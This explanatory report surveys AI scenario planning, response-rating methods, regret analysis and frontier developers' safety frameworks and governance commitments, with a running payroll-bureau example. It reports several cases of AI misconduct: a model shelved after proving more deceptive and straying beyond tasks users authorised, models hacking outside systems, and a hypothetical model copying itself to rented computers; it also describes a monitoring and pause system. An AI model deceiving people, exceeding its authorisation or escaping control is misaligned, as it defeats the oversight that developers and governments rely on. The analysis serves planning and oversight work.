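A scenario is a course of events that planners use to test plans, without claiming that it is the most likely. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office developed with more than 70 experts in 2023, using a five-step method.

1. Choose the uncertainties. The office picked five factors that matter greatly and are hard to predict, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate.
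2. Give each factor two extreme but plausible outcomes. Five factors with two outcomes each make 2^5 = 32 combinations.
3. Remove combinations that don't make sense. Checking each outcome against every other left 13.
4. Choose a contrasting few. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.
5. Write a narrative for each.

The 2026 edition has six factors because the office separated job losses from AI adoption, and it scores each from 1 to 5.

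| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Cautious adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Open models nearly match closed ones; attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most tasks; the economy booms |
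| Transformation Economy | The same | Large job losses; profits go mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, with misaligned AI in control of critical systems |

The scenario pairs that share a level of AI ability are the most instructive. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy start from similar technology but lead to very different outcomes, so a planner who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still not know what to expect from the labour market.

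The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also leaves out any new action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. It suggests two other exercises. In backcasting, planners choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the second, they add a shock, such as the end of a trend that everyone expects to continue.

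If the payroll bureau's plan assumes that slow progress in AI would protect its clerks' jobs, the plan fails even in Slow Burn, where accountancy is among the sectors that lose the most jobs. In Take-Off, the AI available to the public is about six months behind the best and an American partnership controls access, so a plan that relies on one American supplier should include a fallback.

The technical details of a scenario can go out of date quickly. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR estimates that in November 2026 the best models could already complete tasks that take a person about a working week, with a 50% success rate. AI in the scenario also still struggles to produce novel insights, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that OpenAI posted in October. The cautious adoption and modest job losses it describes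 are still possible, so the scenario is still useful for testing business plans, but its description of the technology needs revising.

The choice of scenarios can also bias a plan. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own use and kept only the three scenarios with the more capable AI. It reasoned that the question for the health service was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. The three scenarios are a demanding test of the service's readiness, but they can't show how much money the department would waste if AI progress slowed.

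Most organisations need fewer than six factors. The think tank CFG places five scenarios on two axes: how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. A small firm could place its own scenarios on two axes in an afternoon.

### Scenarios for economists

In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) built three scenarios around whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of the work that human brains can do. In the first, there is no limit, so displaced workers can keep moving to harder tasks and growth continues much as before. In the other two, there is a limit, and machines reach it in 20 years or in five. Wages in both rise at first and then collapse as the economy approaches AGI. Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10% and advised governments to hedge. He suggested, among other things, a small basic income that a government could scale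 up if wages collapsed and that would cost little if they didn't.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer and more detailed set of scenarios. It models the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions and does not assign them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption: share of all work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
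| Assumption: share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Assumption: new human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Result: GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Result: wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Result: wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that people do with AI or hand over to it entirely. In the extreme scenario, this is 50% × 60% = 30%. Cognitive jobs make up 62.4% of employment, so that is 48% of cognitive work. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in this scenario.

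For planning, the timing of the divergence between scenarios matters more than the totals. All three scenarios start from the same measurements in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far are consistent with both a modest future and the first stage of an extreme one. An organisation that waits for unemployment figures to show which scenario it is in may not find out until 2028 or later.

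The model leaves out financial crises, catastrophes, rapid progress in robotics, and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs. The last of these could make the extreme scenario considerably worse for employment. The Anthropic Institute, which is tied to a leading developer, published the paper, but its authors state that the views are their own. Readers can at least change the assumptions in an online version of the model.

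Other scenario sets come with probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% chance that a "moderate progress" scenario would be the closest match to the world in 2030. That scenario includes household robots and AI that completes five-day coding tasks, runs semi-autonomous laboratories and writes high-quality novels. By November 2026, AI could complete coding tasks of roughly that length with 50% success, but the robots may take much longer. A probability for the whole scenario is therefore of little use to a firm that depends on only one part of it.

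### Rating responses instead of ranking risks

An organisation still has to buy solutions to the problems its scenarios describe. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it is easier to work out what a government would have to do in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. For example, officials could already establish who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down.

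Their method, capability-based planning, comes from defence and civil emergencies. "Capability" here means something a government can do, so "response" is clearer in a discussion of AI.

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers cover four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each threat they fix three either-or questions in advance. For cyber attacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether a person approves the decisive action. That makes 2^3 = 8 combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each. If several fit, they take the most severe.
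2. List responses. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. There are 65.
3. Rate every response in every scenario. Three yes-or-no gates come first: does the response meet a need (applicable), could a competent government improvise it in time (deployable), and would the effort fail without it (necessary)? Two scales from 1 to 3 follow, for effectiveness (E) and for the harm or cost the response itself causes (X).
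4. Apply a decision rule, and count the share of scenarios in which each response satisfies it.

Fixing the questions in advance is meant to stop planners from filling the list of scenarios with whatever worries them most. Twelve of the 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of responses that officials drew from them.

| Rule | Condition a response must meet in a scenario |
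|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, E at least 2, X at most 2 |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X at most 2 |
| Do no harm | E at least 2, X = 1 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, E at least 2 |
| Worst case | Necessary, E at least 2, and the scenario threatens human existence |

A government that changes its attitude to risk can apply a different rule to the same ratings.

The pilot provides limited evidence because the team rated only 13 of the 65 responses, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. But under "decisive only", containing AI systems already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions. All but one of the 13 responses would generally need preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12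 of them at once.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays this stable, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk. But the ranking may be stable largely because four of the five rules have the same requirement for effectiveness, so they would tend to agree whatever the ratings were. The fifth rule set a higher bar and gave a different answer.

### A matrix for the payroll bureau

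The payroll bureau can try the method with three questions of its own: whether someone intends the harm, whether it affects only this bureau or every bureau, and whether it takes hours or months. The answers combine into eight scenarios, which would be a lot of work for a small firm. The bureau therefore uses four, chosen so that for any two questions, each combination of answers occurs once.

| Scenario | Intended? | Who is hit | Speed | Severity |
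|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: AI disables payroll software on payday | Yes | Every bureau | Hours | 3 |
| Theft: a criminal's AI diverts small sums | Yes | This bureau | Months | 2 |
| Price collapse: AI makes payroll almost free | No | Every bureau | Months | 3 |
| Double payment: the bureau's agent pays everyone twice | No | This bureau | Hours | 2 |

Severity 3 means the bureau might close. The managers then rate four responses. Each cell shows a response's effectiveness, then its harm. "N" means nothing else would do the job, and a dash means the response doesn't apply.

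| Response | Attack | Theft | Price collapse | Double payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks run payday by hand | 3, 1, N | 2, 1 | – | 2, 1 |
| Daily check against bank records | – | 3, 1, N | – | 2, 1 |
| Emergency stop on all payments | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | – | 3, 2, N |
| Cash reserve | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, N | 2, 1 |

Counting the scenarios that satisfy each rule gives these scores out of four:

| Response | No-regret | Decisive only | Do no harm | Load-bearing | Worst case |
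|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday by hand | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Daily check | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergency stop | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cash reserve | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The reserve ranks first under "no-regret" and last under "decisive only" because it helps in every scenario but resolves none by itself. A bureau with money for two preparations would probably choose the reserve and payday by hand, which lead under three of the rules. But stopping there would be risky, because the load-bearing column shows that each scenario has a different response that nothing can replace. Leaving out any of the four would expose the bureau in at least one scenario.

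A no-regret measure should do little harm in any scenario, and counting a share of scenarios doesn't test for that. The daily check and the emergency stop tie under "no-regret", yet in the attack scenario the stop would do severe harm by leaving thousands of people unpaid. The bureau should look along the whole row before it labels a response no-regret.

Managers can use the deployable gate to decide what to pay for now. They can stop all payments by phoning the bank, so that measure needs little more than the bank's phone number on the wall. Running payday by hand needs preparation in advance, because clerks who have forgotten how to do it can't relearn it in a morning.

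Nobody has assigned probabilities to the scenarios, but choosing which ones to include has a similar effect. If the bureau replaced the price collapse with a second sudden outage, running payday by hand could score four out of four and tie with the reserve. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of their own library. They also say that their method shows what a government needs, but not what it already has or when it should invest.

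### What games and exercises add

Planners who use a matrix assume that people will follow the plan. Games and tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis or discuss it step by step, give some idea of whether they would.

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game about advanced AI. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes it as a training workshop. Participants play elected officials and their AI advisers in major states, or chief executives and their teams at technology firms. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that the first version was played at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played over four years, almost 200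 hours in total.

The facilitators repeatedly saw the same patterns. Races between developers made the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments, and AI abilities could change the situation very quickly.

In all 43 games, the designers had decided which moves were possible and what followed from them. They built the game to let people feel the tensions of a highly competitive environment, so it is unsurprising that races recurred. Players also face no shareholders or voters, and they get through decades in hours. The people who reported the patterns had run the games themselves. A game can show that capable people, given certain incentives, find it hard to avoid a bad outcome even when they can see it coming. That is a reason to look for the same incentives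 in real institutions, but it isn't evidence of how probable the outcome is.

Exercises without role-play have similar limits. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 exercise in which about 50 economists, AI experts and staff of the International Monetary Fund worked through two scenarios. AI adoption was slow and uneven in one and very fast in the other. Each group first considered what would happen under existing policies, then what governments could do.

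The groups expected trouble during the transition, before the economic gains arrived. Taxes on wages would bring in less just as more people needed support, and investors might borrow heavily against profits that came late. In the slower scenario, they expected licensing rules and unions to protect older workers, while younger ones bore more of the job losses. The exercise produced a useful list of weak points in tax and banking systems. But because the organisers had told everyone to assume AI that could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, the exercise, like the health department's, could not test what happens if governments prepare and the AI doesn't come.

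A small organisation can learn from a much simpler exercise. On a quiet morning, the payroll bureau's manager could announce that the AI supplier has gone offline, that payday is tomorrow, and that nobody may use the agent. By noon the clerks might find that only one of them can log in to the bank and that the written instructions describe last year's software. The bureau has these problems however AI develops, and both are easy to fix.

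### Preparing too much or too little

Sarma and colleagues divide preparations into those that are useful whenever AGI arrives and those that make sense only if it arrives soon, or only if it arrives late. For governments, the first kind includes technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for talking to other countries. The second kind includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume an early arrival, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes a late one. An organisation can adopt a policy of the second kind, but it should write down the date it is assuming so that somebody notices when the assumption fails.

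Some preparations can be only partly postponed. Governments can wait for job losses before paying extra unemployment benefit, but the laws, offices and retraining courses behind it take years to set up. If the economic scenarios diverge only after 2027, a government that starts setting these up then could be too late in the extreme scenario. Lead time therefore matters as much as the expected date of AGI. RAND's researchers accept that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready if AGI arrives within the next few years, and they advise starting with those that are quick.

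The argument for planning for the earliest credible date is that preparing too late could do much more harm than preparing too early. If AGI comes early and nobody is ready, dangerous systems could be in use without safeguards, whereas if it comes late, the organisation has only acquired some expertise sooner than necessary.

Sarma and colleagues set out objections to the lopsided-cost argument. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and it can block defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument can also justify almost any expense, because one can always imagine a catastrophe that would be worse.

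An organisation can weigh both mistakes by calculating regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for the future that occurs. The payroll bureau can reuse its earlier figures. Suppose that capable office AI would cost it £1.2 million if it did nothing, and that the savings from retraining (£400,000) and the advisory service (£500,000) can be added together.

| Plan | Total cost if the AI arrives | Total cost if it doesn't | Worst regret |
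|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £1,200,000 | £0 | £720,000 |
| Retrain | £830,000 | £30,000 | £350,000 |
| Retrain and launch the advisory service | £480,000 | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| Sell the business | £900,000 | £900,000 | £900,000 |

Retraining plus the advisory service has the smallest worst-case regret, and selling has the largest. Fear of being unprepared doesn't justify the most drastic plan here, because the table also includes the regret from preparing unnecessarily.

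This doesn't fully answer the charge. If a manager insists that the AI would cost the bureau £12 million and that only a sale could prevent the whole loss, selling becomes the clear choice, with a worst regret of £900,000 against more than £10 million for the combined plan. The bureau can fairly reply that it isn't worth £12 million and can't lose more than it has. A government considering human extinction has no such limit, so it has to ask other questions, such as what evidence there is that a measure would reduce the danger and whether something cheaper would do as well. RAND's advice to begin with measures that help in many futures settles the first, inexpensive part of the budget, but not how much more to spend on the worst case, and probably no general rule can settle that.

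### Should a trigger be binding?

Preparations that depend on a date need a trigger. Sarma and colleagues want triggers for reassessment to be concrete, such as AI completing multiweek software projects alone or having substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Even these triggers need more precise definitions. If "multiweek" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, METR's 50% time horizon would reach it around March 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, but the 80% horizon would not until about November. Two planners could therefore adopt the same trigger and act eight months apart. Most adopters also cannot see how much of a developer's research AI has automated.

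RAND's researchers also warn against tripwires that automatically trigger a strategic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests designed to stay difficult for years, and policy changed little each time. The researchers argue that thresholds are hard to choose in advance, that people dispute what they mean when it is time to act on them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

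Supporters of "if-then commitments" want an organisation to decide beforehand who will do what once AI shows a given ability, which means nobody has to predict when that will happen. If everything is still open to discussion when a threshold is crossed, they argue, those who would lose money by acting have a strong reason to prolong the discussion. Developers have voluntarily adopted policies of this kind.

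RAND's historical evidence supports this side at least as well as RAND's own. No government had promised to act when AI passed a bar examination, so it is unsurprising that none did. Those episodes show that milestones change little without commitments, but they can't show what would have happened if governments had made them.

Evidence about real commitments is less encouraging. Mengesha and colleagues observe that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint unless someone can verify and enforce it. They note that Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. Developers' thresholds also differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one. RAND's researchers predicted disputes like the current one over whether Anthropic has already met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A written threshold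 evidently isn't enough if the organisation that wrote it also interprets it, bears the consequences and can rewrite it.

The two sides are partly talking about different responses. An automatic response makes sense when a false alarm does little harm and a delay could do much more. Suppose the payroll bureau's software detects a duplicate payment. Restoring manual approval for two days costs £1,000, and a real fault left running could cost £30,000. Switching automatically is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 30 is genuine (£1,000 ÷ £30,000 = 3.3%). Selling the business, by contrast, was worthwhile only if the AI had at least a 75% chance of arriving, and the bureau couldn't reverse the sale. No indicator in public use is reliable enough to trigger that decision automatically.

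The bureau could therefore have the software suspend the agent's power to approve payments after any duplicate payment, and require a director's signature to restore it. People under pressure to keep the agent running would then have to argue for removing an existing safeguard, which is harder than delaying a new one. For larger decisions, the bureau could commit only to the directors meeting within 14 days and recording their decision and reasons if a competitor halves its prices, or if AI completes 38 of the bureau's 40 trial jobs acceptably. An outside accountant could check the figures, so that the managers who must act on a trigger are not the only ones who decide whether it has been reached.

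## What developers, other companies and governments have adopted

Several developers have published triggers like the ones the payroll bureau wrote for itself. Their frontier safety frameworks set out if-then commitments, which pair capability thresholds with the safeguards that each one requires. Most other companies have done much less, often just adding a few sentences about AI to the risks they list for investors. The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI. All these documents contain promises, some of which can now be compared with what the organisations have done.

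### One threshold, from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

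In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold to Astra, an unreleased model. It described the first steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the later ones in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or did |
|---|---|
| Early August | Internal tests showed large advances in Astra's programming and cyber abilities |
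| 6 August | OpenAI concluded, from those tests and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out Critical ability |
| 7 August | It announced the finding and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| By 18 August | It had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and suspended many other uses of Astra in research until they met stricter security rules |

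OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that Astra was above it. This is sensible when tests may miss an ability. But some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules. OpenAI itself decides whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new rules count as safeguards for the Critical level, and those answers determine whether it satisfied the framework.

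OpenAI says it is slowing down because of both the preliminary evidence about Astra and a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The case therefore can't show whether the threshold would have been enough to make OpenAI slow down without the incident.

The precautions were expensive, which is some evidence that OpenAI took them seriously. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule sets a precise trigger, but the hold on the largest training run is vaguer. OpenAI said it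 wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but did not say how much.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

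OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 is the clearest recent case of a developer giving up a planned release because of a safety test. Alignment is not one of the three abilities that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, so the company applied some other internal standard. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or by what margin GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, passed the same tests.

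A single good decision is also weak evidence of how often the process works. The day after the news about GPT-6.1, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI says its stricter requirements are now slowing releases.

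A decision like this can leave adopters without a model they had planned to use. If the payroll bureau had given two clerks notice because it planned to switch to GPT-6.1 in October, it would have learned only days before the switch that the model wasn't coming. It shouldn't make redundancies or sign client contracts that depend on a model its supplier hasn't released.

### Who decides

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels" and requires a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

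| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | Internal experts write a Risk Report | An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews tests and safeguards | Staff write a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leadership; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| What would stop a release | A judgement that the benefits don't justify the risk, or a commitment to delay that depends on rivals | Inadequate safeguards for a model at High or Critical | An inadequate safety case |
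| What rivals' behaviour can change | Whether Anthropic has promised to delay | How strict the safeguards must be | Whether the company adopts the measures |

None of the three gives an outsider a veto, but Anthropic adds an internal check. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve.

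All three companies also allow themselves to respond to competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic has gone further and rewritten its policy around this problem.

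### Anthropic's conditional promise to slow down

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0, in February 2026, split the policy into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

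Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore promises to delay only in certain situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
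|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
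| Several developers are level, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row does not appear in the policy, but it follows from the others. The situation it describes is also likely, because the leading developers are close together and one careless competitor is enough to create it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when no promise applies. It is free to do the right thing in that case, but outsiders would have no commitment to hold it to.

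If every developer adopted the same clauses, they could help to preserve a safe industry, because each developer would have to keep up with the others' strong safeguards. But they could not create a safe industry, because no developer would have to delay if all of them had weak safeguards. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

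### When has progress doubled?

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other route is the doubling of progress that Cotra described. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

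gain in one year = 9^2 = 81 times

If progress ran at r times the usual rate, the gain would be 9^r. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic give very different years when applied to this example.

| Speed-up | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's lower bound) | 17 times |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 65 times |
| 2 (the threshold) | 81 times |
| 3 (METR's upper bound) | 729 times |

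The central estimate is just below the threshold, and the interval extends far above and below it. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic and Cotra can therefore disagree about whether the company has met the threshold.

Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the wording repeatedly. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI research tools only kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. Anthropic argues that the existing trend might continue in that case, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

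Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026. Some revision is unavoidable when nobody knows how to measure the danger, but revision also lets a developer adjust a standard just before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand, eight days before it first applied that standard to a new model. It argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be correct, but the timing looked convenient.

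### What Anthropic did under the new policy

Meeting the research threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. At that stage, the company plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, improve its search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and publish Risk Reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

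Anthropic has finished part of this work. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system met the goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of the target date. Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met, but it had described the comparison in advance.

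In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic now argues that its models are safe through a set of claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, each supported by narrower ones. This makes weak points easier to find than a single overall rating would. In one section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. Claude may well spot errors in the reasoning, but its approval shouldn't count for much when the question is whether models like Claude can be trusted.

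Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out principles for legislation and describes the steps Anthropic has taken towards them as voluntary.

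The pause is substantial and probably goes beyond what the policy required, since Anthropic would have trouble showing that no competitor was close behind. But pausing general release doesn't necessarily stop training or internal use. The research threshold addresses the danger of models speeding up research inside the company, and holding back a public launch does little to reduce that danger directly.

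### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the EU rules.

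In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices match these rules. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The last two are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework, so the law seems to have widened what the company formally assesses.

These duties make some voluntary promises enforceable. A developer that ignores its own framework can now break Californian law. But developers still write their own frameworks, and neither law sets a capability level at which every company must stop. Because a vaguer framework creates a vaguer duty, a cautious legal department has a reason to remove precise triggers.

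### The White House accord

The US government has preferred a voluntary agreement to federal rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Basu). "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI in general. The accord has one page of text and one of signatures (Mascellino, 2026).

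The accord says that companies training and deploying the most capable models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
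4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord's four layers resemble an arrangement that banks use. They address a weakness in the frameworks, where the people who want to release a model may also judge whether it is safe. But the accord names no ability or test result that would require a company to act. If a company's standards are low, all four layers could work perfectly and confirm only that it meets those standards.

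The accord also creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow, and Trump called it morally binding. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, and no Chinese developer did either. Anthropic's promise to delay may require evidence about all its competitors, which the accord therefore can't provide.

The government has since set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence may allow the industry to create a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. This body is so far only a possibility, but it would be a much stronger check than the accord if it had the power to inspect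 and penalise its members.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Two signatories soon gave outside evaluators access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

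These arrangements clearly improve on testing a finished model from outside. An assessor who can read internal messages and logs may notice that a warning went unanswered, or that the version the company tested differs from the one it uses. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic depended on this kind of access.

Comparing METR to a bank examiner still overstates its independence and power. A bank can't choose its examiner, agree the scope of the inspection or end it, and the examiner's agency can impose penalties. METR can only publish its findings. When those are redacted, as in its October assessment, readers have to trust METR's judgement, although that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

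The outside review in Anthropic's policy would help guard against excessive redactions. When a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information a reasonable safety researcher would need, Anthropic must send a nearly complete version to a reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer then comments publicly on the reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the research threshold that triggers a review, which weakens the safeguard, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time.

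### What companies tell their investors

Companies that don't build AI rarely publish anything like a framework. The most systematic evidence about them comes from Form 10-K, the annual report that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form includes a section on the most significant risks to the business, and a company that misleads investors in that section can face penalties.

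Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to over 43% for 2024. Most of the rise came after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

| Where companies mentioned AI in their 2024 reports | Share of companies |
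|---|---|
| In the risk section but not the business section | 26% |
| In both | About 17% |
| In the business section but not the risk section | 7% |
| In neither | About half |

A quarter of companies (top row) saw AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Some may be worried about competitors' AI, fraud or new rules. Banks and property companies mentioned AI much more often as a risk than as part of their business.

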